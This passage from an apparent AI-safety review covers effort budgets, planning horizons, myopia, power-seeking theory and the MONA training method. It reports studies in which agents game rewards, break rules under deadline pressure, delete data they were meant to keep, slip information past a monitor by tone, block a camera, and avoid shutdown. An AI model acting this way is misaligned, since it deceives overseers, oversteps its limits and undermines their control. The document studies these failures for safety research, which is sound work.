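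The rise was uneven. The share was 39% at the second-lowest setting, dipped to 33% at the next, and was about the same at the top two. Only the GPT-5.6 models offered the lowest setting, so part of the difference between the lowest and highest settings may come from comparing different groups of models. Among the GPT-5.6 models alone, the median agent ran 4 evaluations of its ideas and edited 18 lines of code at the lowest setting, compared with 16 evaluations and 246 lines at the highest, although all of them had the same four hours.

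Low effort made the agents cautious, but it also made them of little use. Chi and colleagues scored each submission on a scale where 0.1 represents the project's original code and 1 the best possible result. The average score was 0.094 at the lowest effort setting, slightly worse than the original code, and 0.196 at the highest. This is partly because 19 attempts produced no usable model and scored zero, and 12 of those were at the two lowest settings.

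More effort can also lead an agent to answers it was not supposed to use. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) found that agents repairing software retrieved reference solutions more often at higher effort. At a very high effort setting, GPT-5.6-sol solved 77.3% of tasks in the original environment but only 59.1% in a corrected one. Some of the apparent benefit of effort may therefore have come from finding answers rather than working them out. A lower effort limit would have prevented some of this, because looking for an existing solution also takes effort.

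The same paper describes a more drastic side effect. The model GLM-5.2 passed a code repository cleanup task at lower effort. At maximum effort, it checked its work more thoroughly but also rewrote the repository's history, which deleted a saved version it was supposed to preserve.

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) provides the most direct comparison of reasoning effort and exploitation. All six models it compared exploited their tasks more often at high effort than at low effort, but for three of them the difference was within the margin of error. Each model also exploited at least one task less with more effort. In a simulated sales job, for example, the Claude models exploited less with more reasoning, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro exploited more.

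The trend did not continue when reasoning was switched off. In the two Claude models tested this way, exploitation was at least as high as at any other setting. The paper suggests this may be because a model takes some shortcuts by reflex and uses its reasoning to reconsider them. Deciding that a shortcut is unacceptable also takes computation, so a very tight limit may prevent that decision as well as the search for exploits.

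Studies of models' internal activity also find no simple relationship between longer reasoning and reward hacking. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) trained small models on data that included examples of reward hacking, then measured the internal activity associated with those examples. Letting the models reason in writing increased this activity in some models that had seen a small share of such examples, mainly versions of Llama and Falcon, but not in models trained only on ordinary data. In this experiment, longer reasoning seemed to amplify an existing tendency but not create one.

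Wilhelm and Kao (2026) applied the method to agents in *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States*. Changing the reasoning budget altered both the internal signals and how well they predicted the agent's next action, but more reasoning did not consistently raise or lower either. Internal activity is also only an indirect sign of behavior. The model with the strongest average signal chose exploits in 1.9% of its steps, while a model with a slightly weaker signal did so in 45%.

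### Deadlines and skipped checks

Many tasks include safety steps, such as confirming a purchase with the user or checking a medicine against a patient's records. Skipping these steps is itself a shortcut, and it always takes fewer calls than the full job. Suppose a task takes 10 calls and its safety checks take 4 more, so the full job takes 14 calls (h) and the shortcut takes 10 (e). With a limit of 12, the agent can finish only by leaving out some of the checks. Any limit that allows the full job also allows the agent to skip them, so no budget can enforce the checks.

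In *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, Jiang and Tang (2026) studied how agents respond when following the rules would mean failing at the task. In one example, a user urgently needed to reach Tokyo by 9:00, but a rule forbade air travel. The agent searched for trains, found that the fastest would arrive five hours late, and booked a flight as an exception. With the same rule and train times but no urgency, the agent refused and explained that no permitted route was available.

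Across planning, web, software and medical tasks, GPT-4o met 71.1% of the applicable rules under low pressure and 54.5% under high pressure, while its success rate rose from 60.9% to 69.0%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's compliance fell from 69.2% to 46.8%, and its success rate fell too. Jiang and Tang counted a task as successful even if the agent broke a rule to complete it, which helps explain how GPT-4o's success rate could rise as its compliance fell.

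These tests put pressure on agents by combining urgent language with rules that blocked the user's goal, and the researchers did not vary a budget on its own. The results show what some agents do when they cannot finish a task within the rules, which can happen when a budget is tight. *PropensityBench* (2025), another safety test for agents, applies pressure through approaching deadlines and shrinking computing resources, among other methods.

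Urgent language alone may matter less than a real loss of options. Roth and colleagues threatened some agents with punishment for losing and others with replacement by another model. These threats barely changed how often the agents hacked, and the Claude and Gemini models hacked somewhat less. Taking away guesses had a clearer effect. The two studies used different models and tasks, so comparing them does not show how much the wording contributes.

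Jiang and Tang also tried keeping the pressure away from the planning step. One call to the model condensed the user's messages and the tools' errors into a neutral summary, and a separate call planned from that summary. This reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's loss of compliance from 22.4 to 12.5 percentage points, but GPT-4o's only from 16.6 to 14.6. Asking GPT-4o to review its own plan for violations made its loss slightly worse, at 18 points, and the model used some of the extra reasoning to justify exceptions.

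### Making the shortcut cost more

If the shortcut takes less effort than honest work, a designer can try to raise that effort (e) before setting a limit. Thaman compared the ordinary environment with a hardened one that removed leftover files, protected the grading process, varied intermediate results and verified each step. Exploit rates fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, a reduction of 88%, while task success stayed about the same (83.2% before and 82.8% after). No single measure reduced exploits by more than 42%.

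Removing access can also make honest work harder. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests from the agents, cheating fell almost to zero, but the agents also did worse on the solvable tasks because they could no longer check their code. Letting agents read the tests but not change them restored most of the lost performance, though they could still cheat in other ways.

A budget can help once the shortcut takes more calls than an honest solution. If hardening lengthened the shortcut in the log task from 2 calls to 30, a limit of 15 would allow the honest solution and exclude the shortcut. But the same limit would be too low for many of Thaman's harder tasks, where a typical honest solution took 23 calls. An agent could finish one of those only by using whatever shortcut still fit within the limit. A single limit for every task therefore creates the most pressure to cheat on the hardest ones.

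A designer could instead adjust the budget to each task as the work proceeds. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* evaluates a rule that starts every task at the lowest effort and retries at the highest only if an outside check finds a failure. This avoids giving an easy task more effort than it needs. But the rule depends on a check that the agent cannot fool, because a task is not retried if a shortcut passes the check at low effort.

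Tight limits can also remove much of the benefit of training. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) compared agents before and after reinforcement learning while varying how many turns they could take. The trained agents did clearly better when they had many turns, but their advantage shrank when they had few. On some tasks they then did worse than the untrained agents, even where the limit left considerable room to improve. The paper suggests that training had mostly improved how agents handle long tasks and had not made each step better, and agents don't need skill at long tasks to take a shortcut that requires only two calls.

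Further training can also undo a designer's work on e. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) trained a small model on mathematics problems that came with a hint revealing the answer. It made the hint harder to use by replacing the answer with a calculation, such as 3 × 3 + 3 for 12. The model took longer to learn to exploit the more complicated hints, but by the end of training it earned nearly the maximum reward with all of them.

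In the same experiments, a larger model that read the written reasoning could detect cheating when using the hint took several steps, but missed it when the hint gave the answer directly. The shortcuts that fit within the tightest budgets may therefore be the hardest to notice.

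## Limits on how many steps ahead a planner looks

Many drastic plans have drawbacks at first and benefits only much later. A machine that set out to paint every car it could reach would begin by acquiring factories and paint, and would paint nothing for a long time. A planner that simulates only a few steps ahead would count the early drawbacks but not the later benefits, so it should reject the plan. Limiting planning depth therefore looks like a way to exclude extreme plans while still allowing ordinary ones.

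Whether limiting a planner's horizon works depends on what the planner does when its simulation stops. Most planners add an estimate of the value of everything that would happen afterward, and this estimate can include the distant payoffs that the limit was meant to exclude.

### Three meanings of "horizon"

Researchers use the word "horizon" for three different quantities:

- **Planning depth** is how many steps the planner simulates.
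- **Objective horizon** is how far into the future outcomes count toward the system's objective.
- **Credit horizon** is how long after an action a result can occur and still affect how training rewards that action.

How far ahead a system plans can differ widely from how far ahead its goal lies. A chess program that simulates three moves ahead may still choose each move with the goal of winning a game that will last another forty.

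Designers usually set the objective horizon with a discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1. A reward k steps from now counts for γ^k of its full amount. Researchers often summarize the horizon as 1/(1 − γ) steps, which is 10 when γ is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a fork where an agent goes left if γ is below 0.5 and right if it is above. A choice between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 2 one step later has the same threshold. The agent can simulate both branches to the end whether γ is above or below 0.5, so γ changes how much it values later rewards without changing how far ahead it plans.

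If training rewards an action for results that arrive 100 steps later, a system may learn to take that action without simulating anything. It can therefore learn the opening moves of a long plan even when its planning depth is capped, because the cap changes neither the objective nor the training. A training method called MONA restricts the credit horizon, which is how far ahead results can count toward an action's reward.

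### The depth-n rule

A planner of depth n considers possible sequences of n actions and gives each one a score:

score = r₀ + γ × r₁ + γ² × r₂ + … + γ^(n−1) × r₍ₙ₋₁₎ + γ^n × V(sₙ)

Each r is the reward the planner predicts at one step, and sₙ is the state it expects to reach after n actions. The value term V(sₙ) estimates the total discounted reward from that state onward. The planner takes the first action of the best sequence, observes the result and plans again. The value term usually comes from a neural network trained to estimate it, as in AlphaZero.

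Suppose a machine can either paint one car now for a reward of 3, with nothing left to do afterward, or spend 1 on parts, build a second machine in the next step, and collect a reward of 10 in the step after that. With γ at 0.9, building is worth −1 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 10 = 7.1. Once the machine has bought the parts, the rest of the plan is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, so an accurate value term assigns 9 to that state.

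| Planner | Score for painting | Score for building | First move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth 1, no value term | 3 | −1 | Paint |
| Depth 2, no value term | 3 | −1 | Paint |
| Depth 3, no value term | 3 | 7.1 | Build |
| Depth 1, accurate value term | 3 | −1 + 0.9 × 9 = 7.1 | Build |

The one-step planner with a value term buys the parts even though it never simulates building or using the second machine. If V is exactly right, a planner of depth 1 chooses as well as one of any depth, because V already includes the value that a deeper search would compute. V often doesn't need to be exact. In this example the machine builds as long as V for the state with the parts is above about 4.4, which is less than half the true value.

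A tighter limit on depth also gives the value term more weight. With γ at 0.9, the planner multiplies V by 0.39 at depth 9, by 0.59 at depth 5 and by 0.9 at depth 1. At shallower depths, the decision therefore depends less on fresh simulation and more on results stored in training, which the depth limit does not count. Ruoss and colleagues' chess network is close to the extreme case, since it scores every legal move and searches no further.

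Without a value term, a planner has to simulate far enough to reach the payoff. *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023) calls the smallest depth at which such a planner always acts optimally the effective planning window. This window is 3 for the painting machine. The computation needed can grow exponentially with depth because each extra step multiplies the number of possible sequences. Developers therefore have a strong practical reason to combine a shallow search with a value term.

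### How much depth trained agents need

Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compared planning depths of 1, 5 and 9 on a task where a simulated robot must reach a goal inside two thick circular walls, each with a rotating opening. A neural network steers the robot, and a safety system called a shield checks each action the network proposes. The shield rejects any action that would leave the robot unable to reach safety by a backup maneuver, such as braking. A planner that follows the depth-n rule then picks a replacement, considering only routes from which the backup maneuver would still work.

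The depth-1 planner did much worse than the depth-5 planner, with lower rewards and more interventions by the shield. One step was too few in this task, where V was a learned estimate rather than exact. A depth of 9 produced good performance sooner in training than a depth of 5, but the two ended up equal, so cutting the depth from 9 to 5 would not have made the trained robot less capable.

Banerjee and colleagues included the value term to prevent shortsighted plans. In one of their illustrations, a robot can pass an obstacle on either side, and the two routes look equally good within the planning depth. Beyond that depth, a puddle on the right would slow the robot. The planner goes left because V is lower on the right. The method's safety guarantee comes from the check that the robot can still recover, not from the limit on depth.

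Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues studied planning depth across a wider range of tasks in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020). They used MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learns a model of its environment. MuZero predicts the reward, the policy and the value at every simulated step (*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, 2019), so it has a value estimate wherever the simulation stops.

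One study limited MuZero's search during training to a depth of 1, 2, 3 or 5, or left it unlimited, while keeping the number of simulations the same. It then tested the trained policy without any search. Depth made little difference in most of the eight tasks. Deeper search helped in Go on a small board and in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes into place, though a depth of 2 still gave reasonable results in both. In Minipacman, a simplified version of Pac-Man, deeper search made the policy worse.

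Another experiment varied when MuZero could search. In the table, 0% is the score of an untrained network and 100% is the score of the full system.

| Where MuZero used full search | Median score across tasks |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (training used one-step predictions) | 46.7% |
| Choosing actions during training | 66.7% |
| Computing what the policy should learn | 68.5% |
| Both of these | 90.3% |
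| Both of these, and choosing actions after training | 100% |

Most of the benefit of planning came during training. If a designer banned search altogether once training was over, the agent would typically keep about 90% of its score. In a separate comparison, Hamrick and colleagues found that searching after training added only 7.4 percentage points. The exceptions were Go and Acrobot, a task about swinging up a jointed pendulum, where search after training helped a lot. Also limiting search during training would lower the score more, but the results for depth 2 suggest that the limit would have to be very tight to do so.

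### Errors in the value term

A shallow planner can also exploit errors in its value term. Hamrick and colleagues replaced MuZero's usual search, which concentrates on actions that its policy considers promising, with one that tries every action in turn. Sokoban offers five actions, so five simulations were enough to try each one once and pick the one with the highest value. This depth-1 search performed far worse than the policy alone, even with an exact simulator, so errors in the learned model could not explain the drop.

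The likely cause was that V was least accurate for actions the policy rarely takes. A planner that takes the highest-valued of all the actions tends to pick one whose value V overestimates. Best-of-N fails in a similar way when its proxy makes large errors, and looking only one step ahead did nothing to prevent the failure here. MuZero's usual search mostly avoids the problem by staying close to its policy, and the policy works somewhat like a quantilizer's base distribution.

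*The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar failure. Adding search to a strong agent made it perform worse, even though its model was about as accurate as that of a leading agent that benefits from search. The main problem was again inflated value estimates for unfamiliar actions. Training several value functions and planning with the lowest of their estimates made search helpful. This makes the planner more cautious about unfamiliar actions at any search depth.

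### Holtman's short-horizon agent

A designer who wants a short planning depth to keep long-run aims out of an agent's plans must remove the value term. In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, Holtman (2021) proposes an agent of this kind as a safety feature for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at general problem solving.

The agent learns a model of the real world from its observations. At each step, it uses this model to build a "planning world" that starts from the current situation and ends after N steps. It finds the best policy for the planning world and takes that policy's first action in the real world. The agent can keep acting indefinitely, but every plan covers only N steps. An earlier paper, Holtman's *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020), gives the mathematics of a planner with the same kind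 of limit. In terms of the depth-n rule, its formula sets V(sₙ) to zero.

Holtman claims three safety benefits for the design. First, the agent never begins a plan that invests in new capabilities and pays off only after more than N steps, so its overseers can more easily work out what its actions are for. Second, if the reward function is wrong about events that can happen only in the far future, the mistake has no immediate effect on safety. Third, if people ever had to fight the agent, they could exploit its failure to plan ahead. The third benefit comes from making the agent weaker, while the first two would remove some of its reasons for extreme behavior.

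A limit of N steps excludes only plans that take longer than N steps to pay off. In another of Holtman's examples, an agent makes paperclips and has an input terminal through which people can change its reward function. Making paperclips earns up to 10 in each step. Tampering with the terminal earns nothing in the current step and 10^10000 in the next. An agent that planned one step ahead would make paperclips, but one that planned two steps ahead would tamper. If the task took five steps to pay off, any N large enough to allow the task would also allow the tampering.

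The limit also removes reasons for restraint, because the agent gives no weight to anything after step N, including harm. If dumping paint thinner in a river saves time now and poisons the water after step N, the agent counts the time saved but not the damage. A single step, such as starting a program that runs for years, can also have large and lasting effects. The agent will start the program if it earns enough within N steps, whatever the program does later.

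A reward function can make a short-horizon planner pursue long-run aims, just as a value term can. Suppose the painting machine's designers notice that machines with more parts paint more cars, and they add a reward of 5 for buying parts. A planner of depth 1 with no value term now scores building at 4 and painting at 3, so it builds. *Reward Tweaking* (2020) deliberately does something similar by learning a modified reward that leads a short-horizon agent to maximize its total reward over the whole task. The experiments shorten the horizon by lowering the discount factor, not the planning depth. The modified reward improved performance at every horizon the underlying algorithm could handle, although it was harder to learn at shorter horizons.

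Holtman presents a short horizon as only partial protection. The agent's learned model has to be reasonably accurate, because an action harmless in the planning world could still damage a safety mechanism in the real one. The agent's random exploratory actions could do the same. Holtman argues that no technique can eliminate these risks, so a powerful agent should have several independent safety mechanisms. For example, a short horizon could be combined with an emergency stop button or a device that shuts the agent down when its expected reward becomes suspiciously high.

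### Short horizons and risk-taking

Looking only a few steps ahead can also make an agent more reckless. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that must stop when they run out of a resource. Rewards add to that resource and losses reduce it. An agent with 10 units left can lose at most 10, however bad the outcome is for the people it works for.

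In the main example, an AI assistant helps a user with limited patience. The assistant can ask for more detail, give a moderate answer or give an extremely detailed one. The user ends the conversation if total satisfaction falls to zero.

| Action | Possible changes in satisfaction | Expected change | Expected change if the assistant can lose at most 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | +1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
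| Moderate answer | +10 (90%) or −20 (10%) | 7 | 8 |
| Extremely detailed answer | +10 (95%) or −100 (5%) | 4.5 | 9 |

The moderate answer is best for the user on average. But if the assistant has 10 units of satisfaction left and plans only one step ahead, the extremely detailed answer has the highest score. The cap makes a loss of 100 count as only 10, so a 5% chance of disaster looks better than a 10% chance of a much smaller setback.

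With a longer horizon, the assistant counts all the later rewards it would lose if the conversation ended. Suppose it expects to gain another 200 if the conversation continues. Asking for detail then scores 1 + 200, or 201. The extremely detailed answer scores 9 + 0.95 × 200, or 199, and the moderate answer scores 188. The assistant therefore asks for detail, which is the safest action. Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove more generally that agents with few resources tend to take risks when the horizon is short and to protect themselves when it is long. Agents with ample resources choose the action with the highest expected reward.

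An agent that reaches the end of a task faces a short horizon only once, but an agent like Holtman's plans as if the end were near at every step. If the assistant always looks one step ahead, it keeps choosing extremely detailed answers until it has 50 units, when the moderate answer scores just as well. Starting from 10 units, it needs four good results in a row to reach 50, and there is about a 19% chance that at least one of the four answers is a disaster.

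The value term that brings long-run aims into a short plan would also bring in this concern for the future. Removing that term makes the agent less inclined to invest in distant goals, but also less inclined to preserve its current situation. Larger penalties for disaster would not help, because the assistant cannot lose more than it has, so a penalty of 1,000 affects its choice no more than a penalty of 100. Jarne Ornia and colleagues suggest rewarding a safe alternative instead, which works only if the agent has an action that cannot lead to the disaster.

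The paper's analysis assumes a single resource, perfectly rational agents and known probabilities, so it does not predict how often real systems would behave this way. The risk also arises only when an agent can escape part of the loss from failure. But the paper explicitly includes agents whose horizons are short because of limited computation, which is the situation a cap on planning depth creates.

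### When shorter plans perform better

Planning less far ahead sometimes improves performance, usually because the agent's model of the world is inaccurate and its errors build up as it simulates further. If each predicted step has a 95% chance of being right, a 5-step prediction is entirely right 77% of the time and a 20-step prediction only 36% of the time. This improvement can be mistaken for evidence that a limit makes agents mild.

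*On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lefebvre and Durand, 2025) divides the loss from planning with an imperfect model and a short horizon into bias and variance. The bias is the loss from neglecting later rewards, which would exist even with a perfect model. The variance comes from errors in the model and shrinks as the agent collects more data. Shortening the horizon can reduce the variance by more than it increases the bias. The paper's results suggest that this is especially likely when the agent can observe only part of its situation.

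Lefebvre and Durand define the planning horizon as 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, so they shorten it by discounting more heavily rather than by limiting the number of simulated steps. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) compares planning with a flawed model to overfitting, where a model that fits its training data too closely does worse on new data. A planner that relies too heavily on a flawed model can likewise find a plan that succeeds only in that model.

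The best horizon gets longer as the model improves. In *POMRL* (2022), agents with more data did best with a larger discount factor. Hamrick and colleagues found a similar pattern for the amount of search when they tested MuZero on unfamiliar Minipacman mazes. Performance fell sharply beyond 125 simulations per move with MuZero's learned model, but did not begin to fall until 3,125 with an exact simulator.

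A fixed limit can also be too short in one situation and too long in another. In *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2019) therefore had an agent estimate how much its model's errors would accumulate from each state and adjust its planning depth to match. The agent learned more efficiently this way than with the alternatives they tested.

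All these studies choose the horizon that earns the most reward, whereas a mild agent would settle for less than it could get. Limiting the horizon corrects for errors in the agent's predictions but not for errors in the reward. If the reward is a flawed proxy, a planner with a well-chosen depth will exploit it better, because it will no longer waste effort on long plans that would have failed. It will also find short exploits more reliably, since its model predicts those best.

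## Myopia: objectives that ignore the far future

Limiting an agent's planning depth doesn't change its goal, so distant payoffs can still affect its choices through a value term. A designer can instead make the agent myopic, meaning that its objective, or the objective its developers train it on, ignores consequences beyond a short horizon.

Myopia is different from mildness, and a system can have either one without the other. A machine that cools a room full of computers is myopic if its objective counts only the temperature reading over the next minute. It has no reason to build a second cooler or to stop people from switching it off tomorrow. But if a lower reading always scores higher, the machine isn't mild, because it will run every fan at full power, empty the water tank and spray coolant on the thermometer. A system that manages a reservoir can plan forty years ahead and still be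 mild if it considers only the kinds of plan that engineers ordinarily use and stops searching once it finds one that leaves a comfortable reserve.

Myopia removes an agent's reasons for extreme actions that are rewarded only later, such as gathering resources or behaving well to win trust and then misuse it. The agent still optimizes the proxy just as hard within its horizon. A chatbot trained to win approval for each reply can flatter its user and be rewarded immediately. *Open Problems with Myopia*, an essay on an online forum, gives a more drastic case in which an agent that myopically maximizes a person's approval has an incentive to alter that person's brain chemistry.

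### How much future a discount factor leaves in

With a discount factor of γ, the weights on rewards at all present and future steps add up to

1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + … = 1/(1 − γ)

An agent with a discount factor of γ = 0.9 values a reward of 1 at every step forever as much as an immediate reward of 10. Researchers call this total the effective horizon.

| γ | Effective horizon, in steps | Share of the weight that lies beyond it | Weight of a reward 100 steps away |
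|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 25% | Almost 0 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 35% | 0.00003 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 37% | 0.37 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 37% | 0.90 |

More than a third of the weight can lie beyond the effective horizon, so it is not a cutoff. For any discount factor γ above 0, a large enough distant reward can also outweigh a nearer one. With γ = 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps away counts for about 0.00004 of its size, so the agent will give up a reward of 1 now for a reward of more than about 23,000 then. To make the agent ignore distant rewards of any size, a designer has to set γ to 0 or give zero weight to everything after a fixed number of steps.

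The horizon's length in real time also depends on how long each step lasts. An effective horizon of 100 steps lasts less than two minutes for an agent that acts once a second and more than three months for one that acts once a day.

### Power-seeking at different discount factors

One argument for myopia is that far-sighted agents have reason to seek power, because power helps with almost any long-term goal. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, gave this idea a mathematical form. They define the power of a state as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

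POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V* is the highest total discounted reward the agent can get starting from state s. R(s) is the reward for starting in s, which the agent cannot influence. The factor in front turns the total into an average per step.

The table gives three states from one of their examples, where each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1.

| What the agent can do from the state | Power at γ = 0 | Power as γ approaches 1 |
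|---|---|---|
| Nothing (it has shut down) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Stay, or visit a neighboring state that sends it straight back | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Stay, or move to a neighboring state and remain there | 0.67 | 0.67 |

At γ = 0, the last two states have equal power because each offers two possible next states, and nothing after the next step counts. As γ rises, being able to stay in the neighboring state becomes an advantage.

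*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) proves a general version of this. If actions have predictable results and the rewards are independent draws from the same distribution, then at γ = 0 the most power-seeking action is the one leading to the state with the most immediate successors. When γ is higher, a different action may seek more power.

Suppose an agent can enter a lobby with ten doors, each opening onto a room it can never leave, or a corridor with a single door to a station. From the station it can reach 1,000 places and settle in any of them. With random rewards between 0 and 1, the lobby's power is 0.91 at every γ, the expected value of the best of ten rewards. The corridor's power is

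0.5 × (1 − γ) + 0.999 × γ

This is only 0.5 at γ = 0, but it exceeds the lobby's power once γ passes about 0.82, an effective horizon of five to six steps.

An agent with γ = 0 doesn't seek power, even in the short term, because it moves to whichever next state has the highest reward. If the rewards are independent draws from the same distribution, every next state is equally likely to be the best, however many options lie beyond it.

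Turner and colleagues' results on which actions are optimal also depend on γ. One result covers every value from 0 to 1. An action that gives the agent a copy of all the options another action gives, and possibly more, is optimal for at least as many reward functions. This result requires an exact symmetry that few environments have. A more widely applicable result covers only γ = 1, where the agent maximizes its average reward over an unlimited future. For most reward functions, such an agent does best by avoiding shutdown, since shutdown is a single permanent state and staying active gives access to many others.

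Power changes continuously with γ, so an action that strictly gains power at γ = 1 also does so when γ is close enough to 1. Turner and colleagues conjecture but have not proved that agents with γ near 1 tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

These results support the idea that myopia weakens the incentive to seek power. But they rely on counting reward functions by swapping rewards among states, which is not how designers choose rewards. They also assume perfectly optimal agents in finite, fully observable environments.

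### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

An agent with γ = 0 is of little use for most long tasks, because the early steps earn nothing by themselves. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, proposed a way around this. MONA, which stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", trains each action on the immediate reward plus an overseer's judgment of how useful the action will be later. The overseer can be a person or an AI model. Training works as follows:

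1. The agent attempts the task, and the developers record each step.
2. The overseer rates how much each action seems to help with the rest of the task, without seeing what it led to.
3. The training program splits the record into single steps and adds the overseer's rating to any immediate reward for that step.
4. It reinforces each action according to the total for that step alone.

Ordinary reinforcement learning also credits each action with the rewards that follow it. MONA replaces that credit with the overseer's forecast, which plays the same role as the value term in a planner of depth 1. Distant payoffs still count, but only as far as the overseer foresees them. MONA learns an optimal policy if the forecasts match what an optimal agent would go on to earn, and does at least as well as a human expert if they match what the expert would go on to earn.

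MONA targets reward hacks that take several steps. Suppose an agent can disable a sensor at step 1 and collect undeserved reward at step 2. Ordinary training passes the reward from step 2 back to step 1, so the agent learns to disable the sensor. With MONA, it learns this only if the overseer rates disabling the sensor at least as highly as the alternatives. The overseer does not need to identify the hack, and will often rate the action low because it looks strange.

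### Three tests

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, using the same rewards for both. Two of the settings used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, and had two steps per task.

In the programming setting, the model wrote ten tests for a problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model scored the tests from 0 to 1 for validity and correctness but was not asked to check how much of the problem they covered. The code's score was the share of the model's own tests it passed, minus a small penalty for length. The experiment used 649 training problems and 500 evaluation problems, with ten training runs for each method.

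After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was hacking this reward. When the task was to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, each on an already sorted list, and its code returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent wrote code that sorted the list. It earned less measured reward than the ordinary agent but did better on a separate set of high-quality tests.

In the loan setting, the model summarized an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the application using only the summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time, while comparing income with expenses predicted it 70% of the time. A right answer earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

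The MONA agent came close to this maximum, and the ordinary agent exceeded it. A monitor penalized summaries that mentioned nationality, but the ordinary agent almost never triggered it. The agent had learned to convey nationality through tone, describing the same finances more favorably for Welsh applicants than for English ones. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the ordinary agent's performance dropped sharply, but the MONA agent's did not.

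The third setting, Camera Dropbox, is a simulated 4×4 grid in which an agent should push only one box into a hole. Each box pushed in earns 1 point and each step costs 0.01. The task ends when a camera detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push in two. The researchers varied the number of steps over which the agent optimized, from 1 to the full 50. With a horizon of one step and accurate approval, the agent pushed in a single box. With longer horizons it learned to block the camera.

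Camera Dropbox also shows that the safe range of horizons depends on the task. With random errors in the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, though some horizons still gave good performance without hacking. When blocking the camera took more boxes, and therefore more steps, longer horizons became safe. Similarly, a safe search budget has to be large enough for the task but too small for the exploit.

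Another experiment started with an agent that always blocked the camera. MONA trained it to stop, so the method can remove the hack as well as keep an agent from discovering it.

### What the overseer has to get right

MONA does not prevent hacks that take a single step. In the programming setting, agents sometimes wrote code that recognized each test input and returned the expected output, and the length penalty was meant to discourage this. Farquhar and colleagues argue that single-step hacks are usually easier to notice than those spread over many steps, and advise making each step no larger than an overseer can judge accurately.

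The programming result also depended on how the overseer rated the tests. Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP, raised this with David Lindner, who co-wrote the paper. Filan said that if the overseer scored only correctness, ten trivial tests would earn as much as ten thorough ones, and nothing in MONA would discourage the trivial ones. Lindner replied that the model scoring the tests probably also favored thorough ones, although its instructions mentioned only correctness, and that a human overseer would do the same. The researchers did not run a version that scored only correctness.

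Filan also raised an objection from the researcher Richard Ngo. Suppose an AI is writing a book and the overseer approves its first paragraph after imagining how the book will turn out. If the overseer imagines a best-seller but doesn't notice that it will be propaganda for AI, approving the paragraph rewards the first step of a bad long-term plan. Lindner accepted that a superhuman system might make a harmful strategy look good at every step. But he argued that MONA gives it no added incentive to do so, and that the hacks a system is likely to try first will look worse to people than an honest plan.

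Checking what happens after each action to improve the overseer's judgment can bring the hacks back. In one version of the loan setting, each summary was given to a fixed copy of the model, and the resulting loan decision was scored to determine the approval. The agent again learned to convey nationality through tone, because doing so led the fixed copy to the rewarded decision. If the overseer goes further and bases its approval on the final results of the agent's own actions, MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

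A more capable forecaster can cause a similar problem. If the overseer used a prediction market to rate the loan summaries, traders might spot the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high score. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why traders expected it to score well.

In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) tested approval learned from data. He first confirmed the original contrast using data that Farquhar and colleagues had released, without repeating the full training. He then trained two simple models, one to predict whether an action would lead to the intended behavior and the other whether it would lead to hacking. He used the difference between their predictions as the approval.

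| Method | Runs with reward hacking | Runs with intended behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning (original data) | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval (original data) | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval (Heath's best run) | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The agent with learned approval did not hack, but it rarely did the task either. An agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to hack, so this result is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. Heath trained this agent for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and ran most configurations only once. Longer training might have made the agent more useful or brought the hacking back. He also did not test the two language-model settings.

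### The cost of MONA and the missing guarantee

MONA almost always gets less of the measured reward than ordinary training, because ordinary training optimizes that reward over the whole task. Getting less is an advantage when the extra reward would come from hacking, but MONA can also exclude good ideas that the overseer does not understand. In 2016 DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts first took for a mistake and later recognized as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say such a move would be difficult, if not impossible, to learn with MONA. They preferred better monitoring for the systems of early 2025 and did not recommend MONA for them, but thought that much more capable systems might need it.

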